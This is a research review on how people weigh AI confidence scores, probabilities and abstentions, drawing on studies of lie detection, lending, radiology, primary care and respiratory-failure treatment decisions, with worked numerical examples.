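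These correlations compare different people, so they do not prove that copying the AI's confidence caused the mistakes. The experiment by Li and colleagues also had no group that completed all 120 cases without an AI, which would have shown how much self-confidence drifts with practice. But if the AI's confidence influences a person's, the two scores are not independent. This matters for any workplace that combines them, for example by letting the more confident of the two decide.

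### Confident accusations of lying

People may also resist a confident prediction because of what it implies about someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 participants to judge whether written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation were true. Some accounts came with a reason to suspect a lie, such as a possible insurance payment. Each account appeared beside a fictitious AI's verdict, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The researchers told participants that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and chose its verdicts to match that rate.

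Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale, which the researchers converted to 0 to 100. On average, participants placed accounts that the AI judged to be lies 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI had, and accounts it judged to be true only 5 points closer to the deceptive end. Their verdicts differed more from the AI's when the AI was more confident.

That last finding calls for caution because the scale itself produces some of it. Suppose someone starts at 50 and always moves halfway towards the AI's verdict. If the AI says 45, this person moves to 47.5 and ends up 2.5 points from the AI. If the AI says 5, the person moves to 27.5 and ends up 22.5 points away. The gap is wider for the confident verdict even though the person has moved much further in response to it. The difference between accusations and favourable verdicts is harder to explain this way, since the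 scale is symmetrical.

A comparison of rankings also shows directly that participants lost accuracy. Given one true and one false account, the more accurate AI would rate the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, but participants who saw its verdicts did so only 76% of the time. Greater reluctance to call people liars would not by itself cause this loss, because moving every accusation towards the truthful end while keeping the accounts in the same order would have left the figure at 90%. Participants must have rated some lies above true accounts that the AI had placed correctly.

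Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot lies and dislike making accusations. Participants did depart further from the AI's judgments if they thought they were better than it at the task. But participants earned nothing for correct answers and faced no consequences for false accusations, so an investigator whose verdict could end an insurance claim may behave differently.

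### When calibrated confidence is hard to use

A confidence score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibration is not enough when the person using the score also has their own opinion, because a score can be correct on average and still be misleading given what that person thinks.

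In an invented example, a lender has 400 loan applicants and uses a 50% chance of repayment as its decision threshold. The loan officer first judges each applicant as doubtful or promising. The table shows how many repay.

| | Model's probability 40% | Model's probability 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer doubtful** | 45 of 150 (30%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| **Officer finds promising** | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
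| **All applicants** | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the officer's judgment is also informative, since 55% of the applicants the officer considers promising repay, compared with 48% of those the officer considers doubtful. Yet only 40% repay when both the officer and the model are favourable. This could happen if some applicants have inflated their stated income, which improves both the officer's opinion and the model's score. When only the officer is favourable, the reason may be real information that the model doesn't have, such as a reference from an employer.

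The best policy is to approve applicants when exactly one of the officer and the model is favourable, which gives the right decision in 270 of the 400 cases. But few officers would refuse an applicant they favoured because the model agreed. A sensible officer who approves someone at one pair of confidence levels will also approve when both levels are higher, a policy Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call monotone. The best monotone policy here is to approve when at least one of the two is favourable, which gets 260 cases right.

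They propose a further requirement called human-alignment. If either the human's or the model's confidence rises and the other does not fall, the actual chance of the outcome should not fall by more than a small tolerance α, except in a small fraction of cases. In the table, the chance falls from 70% to 40% as the model's probability rises for promising applicants, so the tolerance would have to be very large.

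They also prove that if a model meets this requirement with tolerance α, some monotone policy is close to the best possible one. When every correct decision is worth 1 and every wrong one is worth 0, the loss is at most 2.5α, so a tolerance of 2 percentage points would lower accuracy by no more than 5 points. The proof does not show that people will find this intuitive policy.

One way to meet the requirement is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the human's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. For the promising applicants in the table, the model would then display 70% instead of 40%, and 40% instead of 60%. This requires the officer to give an opinion before seeing a number. The lender also needs enough past outcomes at each level of confidence, and it has none for the applicants it refused.

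The evidence that alignment helps in practice is limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed data from people doing four different tasks with AI advice, and found that decisions tended to be better in tasks where the AI's confidence was better aligned with people's own. But four tasks is a small sample, and the tasks differ in other ways that could affect how useful the advice was.

### Deliberately inaccurate confidence

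People who read a confidence score correctly may still give the advice too little weight. If they do, a designer can compensate by overstating the confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this with four tasks in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. One task was predicting people's incomes from census data, and the others involved paintings, photographs of cities and sarcastic comments. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a model, and it was right about 80% of the time.

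Before changing the confidence, they recorded how people responded to it. In the income task, participants were right 70.1% of the time alone and 73.6% after seeing the advice, well short of the 80% they would have reached by copying it. They left their original answer as it was in about half the cases. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find a new way of displaying confidence that would lead to better final answers. The formula was

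displayed log odds = k × (original log odds) + m,

where the log odds are the logarithm of the odds that the advice is right, and k and m are numbers that the researchers fitted. With k = 1 and m = 1, for example, an original confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer never changes.

In new tests, people gave better final answers when they saw the modified confidence. Like the coarse signal in the lending experiment, this display pushed people towards good advice they had been underweighting, but it would also make wrong advice more persuasive.

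Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not suitable for practice. The method would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly. Participants received no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to discover that the displayed confidence was too high.

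Understating confidence can also serve a different purpose, which is to improve people's own calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with a model that was right 94% of the time and then worked without it. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and usually close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the model's classifications.

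Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated when working alone. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The participants had started out far too certain, and those who saw the cautious probabilities seem to have learned to express less certainty in general.

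This fits the finding that people's self-confidence moves towards an AI's. A novice who is right 70% of the time would become overconfident by matching the confidence of a highly accurate, well-calibrated model. Overstating the model's confidence can thus improve the decisions people make with it, while understating it can help them judge their own ability, so a designer cannot get both effects by distorting one number in one direction.

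### Learning to correct a misleading score

People might not need a perfect confidence score if they can learn from experience how to read it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 participants in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw moving dots for one second, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

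The AI was right half the time for everybody. The researchers randomly varied whether its confidence was sensible, too high, too low, or reversed, so that high confidence was a sign of error.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low, and ended up as accurate as those who saw sensible scores. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for: 44% of participants in that group failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. People expect a higher number to mean that the AI is more likely to be right, and many could not unlearn this. This makes the loan example more worrying, because the best policy there also requires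 the officer to sometimes trust the model less when the probability is higher.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation:

perceived log odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × stated log odds.

After each round, participants compare the result with what they expected and adjust both baseline trust and sensitivity by a fraction of the difference. Under the average values that the researchers estimated for the overconfident AI, a new participant who sees a confidence of 90% believes the AI has an 86% chance of being right. If the AI is wrong, that belief falls to about 77% the next time it states 90%. By the end of the experiment, participants' belief that the AI was right when it stated 60% had fallen from about 70% to about 32%.

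If people can learn this quickly, a display that deliberately overstates confidence may work only briefly. Participants in the income task had no chance to notice the overstatement, but workers who received immediate feedback would probably notice it.

### How much feedback exists in real assessments

The experiment made learning unusually easy. Participants got immediate feedback in every round, and the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that a perfect learner would have been correct 97% of the time. Participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing, as it normally is in courts and banks. A judge may not find out for months whether a defendant returned to court, and a loan can take years to repay. By then, the decision-maker has seen many other cases and may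 not remember the score.

Detecting poor calibration also takes enough cases. Suppose a system is right only 60% of the time when it states 80% confidence. An official would need to learn the outcomes of about 36 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the error by the usual statistical standard. If the system were right 70% of the time, the official would need about 137. Someone relying on memory would presumably need more, and would need separate experience with each level of confidence.

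Missing outcomes can also lead people to misjudge whether a score is accurate. Suppose a calibrated system gives each of 100 defendants a 60% risk of a new offence, and 60 of them would offend if released. The judge releases the 20 who seem most promising, and 8 of them offend. The judge sees a 40% rate of offending among people with a score of 60%, so the score looks too high. But the score was right, and the judge selected well. Of the 80 who stay in jail, 52 (65%) would have offended if released, but the judge never sees that. A judge who concludes that the system exaggerates risk and releases more defendants with this score will find that the additional ones offend more often than expected.

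A court or lender could have staff practise on old cases whose outcomes are known, as participants did before the main task in the 2020 income experiment. Staff would then get feedback without the delay and see enough cases at each level of confidence. But the old cases would still come only from people whom the court had released or the lender had approved, so staff would learn how reliable the system's confidence is for those people and could misjudge its reliability for everyone else.

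## How physicians combine AI probabilities with their own judgment

In a large experiment with radiologists, AI probabilities near the middle of the scale made their judgment worse. Physicians, unlike the laypeople in the confidence-score experiments, often know things that an AI does not, such as the patient's symptoms and history, so a probability in that range should prompt them to rely more on their own judgment.

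### Radiologists with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. They randomly varied whether a radiologist saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and whether they saw an AI's probability for each possible finding. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists looked at fifty examples of its output and had to answer questions about how it worked.

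Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 different patients' cases, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. In these last two groups, the researchers could compare one radiologist's opinions of the same patient with and without the AI.

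Radiologists stated a probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a shadow where the lung should contain air) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability given by five chest specialists was above 50%.

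By this standard, the AI distinguished patients with a finding from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Yet on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdicts, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did bring their estimates 4% closer to the verdicts, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

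The flat average combines two opposite effects. Seeing an AI probability below 20% for a finding made radiologists more accurate than they were without AI, while seeing one in the middle of the scale made them less accurate. The AI gave too few probabilities above 80% to measure their effect reliably. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

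Some of these results depend on the standard used to judge accuracy. When the researchers replaced the specialists' judgments with the average opinion of the other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists, and seeing its probabilities made the radiologists slightly less accurate on average. The contrast between confident and uncertain predictions was more stable across standards. No group saw the AI's verdicts ("present" or "absent") without probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether verdicts alone would have done more or less harm.

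### Why an uncertain prediction can do harm

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading:

log odds of final estimate = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log odds of own estimate.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the finding than among those without it. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly gives both sources full weight (b = 1 and d = 1) and calculates the likelihood ratio only among patients who look the same to them. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading, which is the same automation neglect that the loan officers showed.

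Underweighting the AI cannot by itself explain why radiologists did worse with it. Suppose a radiologist's initial estimate is 30%, and the AI's prediction should raise it to 70%, but the radiologist raises it only to 45%. If the threshold for follow-up is 50%, the decision is the same as it would have been without the AI. If the threshold is 40%, the decision changes to the right one. Adjusting in the right direction but not far enough never makes a decision worse, provided the person gives their own estimate full weight.

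Radiologists also made a second error, which can move their estimates in the wrong direction. They treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a shadow on 320 of the X-rays, and 160 of those patients have pneumonia, so a shadow means a 50% chance of the disease. The AI gives each patient one of three calibrated probabilities. The last two columns show the probability that a radiologist who saw a shadow would reach by treating the AI as independent, first giving it full weight and then a weight of 0.26.

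| AI's probability | Ill, among all patients | Ill, among patients with a shadow | Estimate with full weight | Estimate with weight 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 105 of 150 | 100 of 140 (71%) | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 60 of 200 | 50 of 140 (36%) | 63% | 53% |
| 5% | 35 of 650 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 19% | 40% |

Take a patient who has a shadow and an AI probability of 30%. The correct estimate is 36%, so the radiologist should come down from 50%. But 30% is higher than the 20% rate among all patients, so it looks like evidence of pneumonia. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence calculates as follows:

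- Odds of pneumonia among all patients: 200/800 = 0.25
- Odds among patients with an AI probability of 30%: 60/140 = 0.43
- Likelihood ratio: 0.43/0.25 = 1.7
- Radiologist's own odds of 1, multiplied by 1.7: a probability of 63%

This is a mistake because the AI's probability already reflects the shadow. Half of all patients with a shadow are ill, so a probability as low as 30% is reassuring for one of them. Among these patients, the true likelihood ratio is 50/90, or 0.56, which lowers the odds of illness instead of raising them.

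A radiologist who makes both errors still ends up closer to the truth when the AI's probability is 70% or 5%, but further from it when it is 30%. The experiment produced much the same pattern. AI probabilities between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

The researchers also sorted readings by how much the AI's probability added to what the radiologist already knew. In 23% of readings, the probability pointed one way on its own and the other way given the radiologist's own estimate, like the 30% in the example. Seeing it moved these radiologists' estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdicts. In 52% of readings, it pointed the same way in both cases but added less than it seemed to, and estimates moved 3.2 points further from the verdicts. In the other 25%, it added at least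 as much as it seemed to, and estimates moved 9.5 points closer.

The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they underweighted the AI. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for poor calibration, the estimated weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for their own reading. The model in which radiologists ignored the overlap still fitted best. However, the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

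The AI's poor calibration may also have contributed. In the largest group, its probabilities averaged about 31%, while the specialists found each of the two conditions in about 13% to 16% of patients. If patients assigned a 30% probability actually had a much lower risk, radiologists who took that number at face value would have raised their estimates too far even without any overlap.

If radiologists cannot learn to combine the AI's probability with their own judgment, a hospital might do better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign readings for airspace opacity, given the AI's probability and the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that the AI alone should handle the cases in which it is confident. Even when missing a finding is very harmful, radiologists should handle only about half of the cases, and the AI should abstain in most of those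 by withholding its probability from them. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should be shown the probability in many more cases. The calculation considers one finding at a time and assumes that a hospital would let an AI read some X-rays alone.

### Family doctors and a familiar test

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave physicians an easier problem than the radiologists had. They stated the AI's accuracy and how far its information overlapped with the physicians' own. Nobody could have told the radiologists the exact overlap. The 372 participants were primary care physicians from 21.5% of Denmark's clinics. Each read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative test result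 and answered again.

For some physicians, chosen at random, the result came from a hypothetical AI that used the patient's medical records. For the others, it came from a urine dipstick, a quick chemical test they used routinely. The researchers described both as giving a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones. A positive result is twice as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones (80% against 40%), and a negative result is three times as common among uninfected patients as among infected ones (60% against 20%). A physician who starts with a 50% estimate of infection should move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one, whichever test produced it.

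Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third hardly reacted to the AI. These physicians resembled the others in clinical practice and prescribing but came from clinics that used less technology. Many participants said they did not understand how the AI turned data into a diagnosis or know whether it did so without bias.

Physicians who used the AI responded about correctly to its positive results but too little to its negative ones. They treated the two kinds of result as equally informative, which would lower a 50% probability to 33% after a negative result instead of 25%. They did not make this mistake with the dipstick, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

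In another test, physicians saw both results and were told that the AI had already used the dipstick. A positive AI result should raise the estimate from 50% to 67%, and a positive dipstick should then add nothing. Counting the dipstick as new evidence would raise the estimate to 80%. Despite being told about the overlap, physicians updated almost exactly as much as they did when the two results were independent. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after seeing both positive results than after seeing the AI's alone.

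Some of the physicians' caution about the AI may have been reasonable. They had years of experience with dipsticks, but they had never used the AI and had only the researchers' word for its accuracy. The AI also used information that was already in the patient descriptions, such as other illnesses and current prescriptions, so its result gave physicians less new information than the dipstick's did. But physicians who ignored another overlap that the researchers had pointed out probably did not adjust carefully for this one.

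Huang and colleagues suggest designing the AI to avoid the problem. It could combine several test results and show only the combined result, or it could report only what it adds to the information a physician already has. The second option would also work for the radiologists' problem, but the AI would first need to know each physician's own estimate. The study provides less evidence about uncertainty estimates for individual patients, because the stated accuracy was the same for every patient.

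### Probabilities with and without explanations

A probability often appears beside an explanation, which may change how people read the probability. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the combination on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs was best for a patient. They divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. In a preliminary test, the students had chosen the right drug 62% of the time, while the AI was right 73% of the time.

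The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups of 64 or 65. Two groups saw a plain recommendation, such as "AI recommends medication B". The other two saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. Within each pair, one group also saw the medical reasoning behind the advice.

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 73% of the time, the net gain was 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). But explanations also made students more certain of their answers, even when the advice was wrong. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy most, by 12.4 points, among capable students who had been suitably unsure of themselves.

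Khanna and colleagues also report that, when the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy more for students who saw probabilities (6.6 points) than for those who saw a plain recommendation (3.1 points). These figures measure the effect of adding an explanation within each format, not whether the probabilities themselves helped or harmed. The accuracies below are invented, but the gaps between the columns are the ones the researchers found.

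| When the AI is wrong | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | 40.0% | 36.9% |
| Probabilities, if they help | 46.0% | 39.4% |
| Probabilities, if they harm | 38.0% | 31.4% |

The finding fits either of the last two rows. Isolating the effect of the format requires comparing the two groups that saw no explanation, and the figures of 6.6 and 3.1 do not provide that comparison. The difference between these figures is also less certain than the overall effect of explanations, because the AI was wrong in about a quarter of the cases, which left only about 260 decisions per group.

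One exam question suggests how an AI's explanation could give students a reason to dismiss the uncertainty in its probabilities. The question described a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The AI assigned a probability of 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. According to its explanation, fenofibrate works especially well against high triglycerides, but statins such as atorvastatin should come first.

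A designer could instead use the AI's confidence to decide when to show an explanation. Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining only the 15% of recommendations with the highest confidence would achieve 70% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 52% for explaining every recommendation. They calculated this from the existing answers and did not test the policy on new students. The students also saw no patient and read the same question as the AI, so they had only their medical knowledge with which to judge its advice.

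### An override rate without clinicians

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects of confidence in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*. They state that a new framework reduced overrides of an AI's diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. The override rate was 1.7% for diagnoses with 90% to 99% confidence and 99.3% for those with 70% to 79% confidence. They attribute these patterns to clinicians' trust, but no clinicians accepted or overrode diagnoses in the study.

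The researchers took 6,689 records of heart and circulatory disease from a database of patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, produced a diagnosis from each record and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then determined whether the diagnosis counted as accepted or overridden. For diagnoses with the clearest reasoning, it was

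score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length,

and a score below 0.55 counted as an override. Similarity measures how closely the AI's wording matched the diagnosis that the hospital's doctors had recorded. The length score is 1 for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for others.

Confidence is an input to the formula, so high-confidence diagnoses were bound to have fewer overrides. With a confidence score of 0.9, confidence and length alone contribute at least 0.45 + 0.14 = 0.59, which is above the threshold, so the formula accepts the diagnosis even if it barely resembles the one in the record. The fall from 87.64% to 33.29% came from adjusting the formula's settings. The researchers plan to compare the formula's results with real physicians' decisions in later work.

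The paper also misreports the count behind the 1.7%. It gives 390 overrides among 2,298 high-confidence diagnoses, which would be 17%, but the totals imply 40 overrides, so the percentage is right. Neither the count nor the percentage is evidence about how clinicians respond to confidence scores.

### What clinicians do when they see the AI's certainty

Evidence from clinicians is scarce. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies found in a May 2025 search, each with at least 30 health professionals. Only two tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one, which used recordings of the heart's electrical activity, clinicians diagnosed more accurately overall when they saw how certain the AI was, but their performance fell when the AI was highly certain, which the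 reviewers suspect was due to automation bias. In the other, on chest X-rays, experts benefited from explanations when the AI's certainty was low, while non-experts did not.

The first result does not necessarily conflict with the radiology experiment, in which confident predictions helped, because such predictions can help only if they are usually right. The radiologists benefited mainly when the AI ruled a finding out, which was correct for most patients. A wrong prediction made with high certainty gives clinicians a strong reason to abandon a correct diagnosis.

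The review also shows that little of this research resembles ordinary practice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, 12 used simulated AI advice, and one followed clinicians' use of AI over time. Unlike the colour-judging experiment, none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. Only 13 studies separated correct from incorrect advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure whether clinicians trust an AI when it deserves trust, which is close to what this report calls selective reliance.

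A registered trial, NCT07457840, would test intervals in this way. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the researchers plan to recruit 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each will read eight descriptions of patients with chest pain or breathlessness and give probabilities for five possible diagnoses before and after seeing an AI's output. The researchers will vary whether the output includes a 95% interval, and half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading. As of May 2026, recruitment had not begun.

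The trial will also vary who combines the evidence. In some cases, clinicians will see the AI's probability and update their own estimate. In others, the computer will update the estimate and display the result. This could correct underweighting, but it could also repeat the radiologists' other error of ignoring the information that the clinician and the AI share. In the pneumonia example, if the computer multiplies the clinician's odds by a likelihood ratio that ignores this overlap, it will turn 50% into 63%, when the right answer is 36%.

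Participants will also choose diagnostic tests, so the trial could show whether intervals lead them to seek more information. It is less suited to showing whether intervals help more when the AI is wrong. The planned sample gives an 86% chance of detecting the intervals' expected average effect on accuracy, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of that size between their benefit for misleading predictions and their benefit for accurate ones. The result will also depend on whether misleading predictions come with wider intervals, which the registry entry does not specify. If those intervals are as narrow as the others, clinicians who read them correctly will have no warning that the prediction is wrong.

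## When the system declines to predict: 259 clinicians

For the radiologists, the best policy seemed to be for the AI to abstain, or withhold its probability, in most uncertain cases. This assumed that they would read an X-ray the same way whether the AI had abstained or they had no AI at all. An experiment with 259 clinicians tested this assumption. Clinicians who read that the AI had deferred to them left more patients without needed treatment than clinicians working with no AI.

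### How a system decides when to abstain

The simplest rules use the model's own probability. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse a rule based on entropy, a standard measure of how undecided a prediction is. If p is the model's probability, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when the predicted probability is 50%. The designer sets a limit, and the system withholds every prediction whose entropy is above it. With a limit of 0.9 bits, the system withholds predicted probabilities between about 32% and 68%.

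This rule has two weaknesses. Entropy, like a confidence score, depends only on p, not on how much evidence supports it. The rule also withholds scores in a range centred on 50%, which may not be the decision threshold. A judge who detains defendants scoring above 35% would see a score of 31%, which is a close call, but not 65%, which is fairly clear.

A designer can instead look for the scores at which the model does worse than people. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) did this for the task of detecting animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time and the model about 97%. The researchers chose a range of scores that sent about 1% of the photographs to a human, which would cut a month's human work from about 302 hours to three. The model was right on 98% of the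 photographs it kept and 58% of those it deferred. A third approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors.

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of abstention without watching anyone use the system. They take people's unaided answers from old data and assume that people would give the same answers after an abstention. But people may answer differently when they are told that the model has abstained.

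### Nine patients, three decisions each

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited clinicians in nine American states. Most were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each read nine descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, or severe breathlessness. It has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment:

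- pneumonia, treated with antibiotics
- heart failure, treated with diuretics, which remove excess fluid
- chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, treated with steroids

A patient could have any combination of these or none, so every case required three decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the true diagnoses.

Clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's scores for all three conditions, from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the condition was likely. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before continuing, they had to confirm that this message meant the AI might or might not have rated the condition as likely, and that they should judge for themselves.

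The researchers had 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients. They used the true diagnoses to choose 28 predictions for the system to withhold, and only about one in ten of these was right. The main results concern decisions about these 28.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
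| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Each row comes from a separate statistical model that adjusts for differences between patients and clinicians, so the error rates do not average exactly to the overall accuracy.

A false positive might be a patient without pneumonia who receives antibiotics, and a false negative might be a patient with pneumonia who doesn't. Among 100 patients with one of these conditions, clinicians without AI would leave 31 untreated for it. Clinicians who saw the deferral message would leave 42 untreated, nearly the same number as clinicians who saw a prediction that was usually wrong.

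Withholding the predictions therefore prevented the unneeded treatment caused by automation bias, but not the missed treatment. Compared with showing them, it spared 14 in every 100 patients without the condition an unneeded treatment and made almost no difference to patients who had it. Compared with having no AI, it did not improve these decisions and led to more missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure, because a severe infection can worsen while the patient waits for antibiotics.

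The other 107 predictions were shown to both groups and were right 91% of the time. Clinicians made the correct treatment decision in these cases 76% of the time without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with abstentions. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of the two sets, was about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. A hospital using this AI would make more correct treatment decisions on average with abstention than without it, but would miss more treatments in the cases where the AI abstained.

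### Which differences are solid

Compared with decisions made without AI, showing clinicians the mostly wrong predictions significantly lowered accuracy, from 62% to 50%, and increased both kinds of error. Withholding the predictions significantly increased missed treatment, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not significant. Jabbour and colleagues did not test the AI groups against each other. Since a 7-point difference was not significant, the 5-point difference between showing and withholding predictions could easily be due to chance.

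The researchers had also registered diagnosis, not treatment, as their primary outcome. Diagnostic accuracy on the 28 predictions was 63% without AI, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them withheld, so abstention looks almost harmless by this measure. Missed diagnoses, like missed treatment, rose with abstention, from 39% without AI to 46%, but this increase was not significant. The researchers reasonably emphasise treatment because it is what affects patients, but this means the evidence for undertreatment comes from a secondary outcome.

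The subgroup results are exploratory, and the researchers did not test them for significance because the groups were too small. Missed treatment was 13 points higher when the AI abstained than when there was no AI among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. Experience may teach people what an abstention means, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

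### Why silence about a condition may count against it

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two causes. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the AI had not found the condition, even though they had just confirmed that it did not mean this. Or they may have shown availability bias, giving more weight to what was on the screen. If the AI shows scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia, the first two come to mind more easily.

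Either cause would make clinicians say "no" more often to the condition the system declined to predict, whether or not the patient had it. The diagnoses fit this well, because missed diagnoses rose by 7 points and false positives fell by 7, from 28% to 21%. The treatment decisions fit less well, because missed treatment rose by 11 points but unneeded treatment did not fall. Perhaps the message also made clinicians worse at telling patients with the condition from those without it, or perhaps the estimates are too rough, since the 95% interval for unneeded treatment with abstention runs from 19% to 68%.

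An experiment could separate the two causes by withholding all three scores for some patients. No other condition would then stand out on the screen, so any remaining rise in missed treatment would suggest that clinicians misread the message.

### How much a real system could gain

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, something no working system could do. They did this to study how clinicians react to abstention separately from how well a system chooses when to abstain. A real system would withhold many more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

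The clinicians' figures give a rough idea of how this would affect accuracy. If abstention is neutral, as simulations assume, withholding a wrong prediction raises accuracy by 12 points, from 50% to 62%, and withholding a right one lowers it by 5, from 81% to 76%. Abstention would then raise overall accuracy if more than 29% (5/17) of the withheld predictions were wrong.

Suppose the deferral message itself causes the 7-point drop from 62% to 55%. The gain from withholding a wrong prediction then shrinks to 5 points, and the loss from withholding a right one grows to 12. Abstention then helps only if more than 71% (12/17) of the withheld predictions are wrong.

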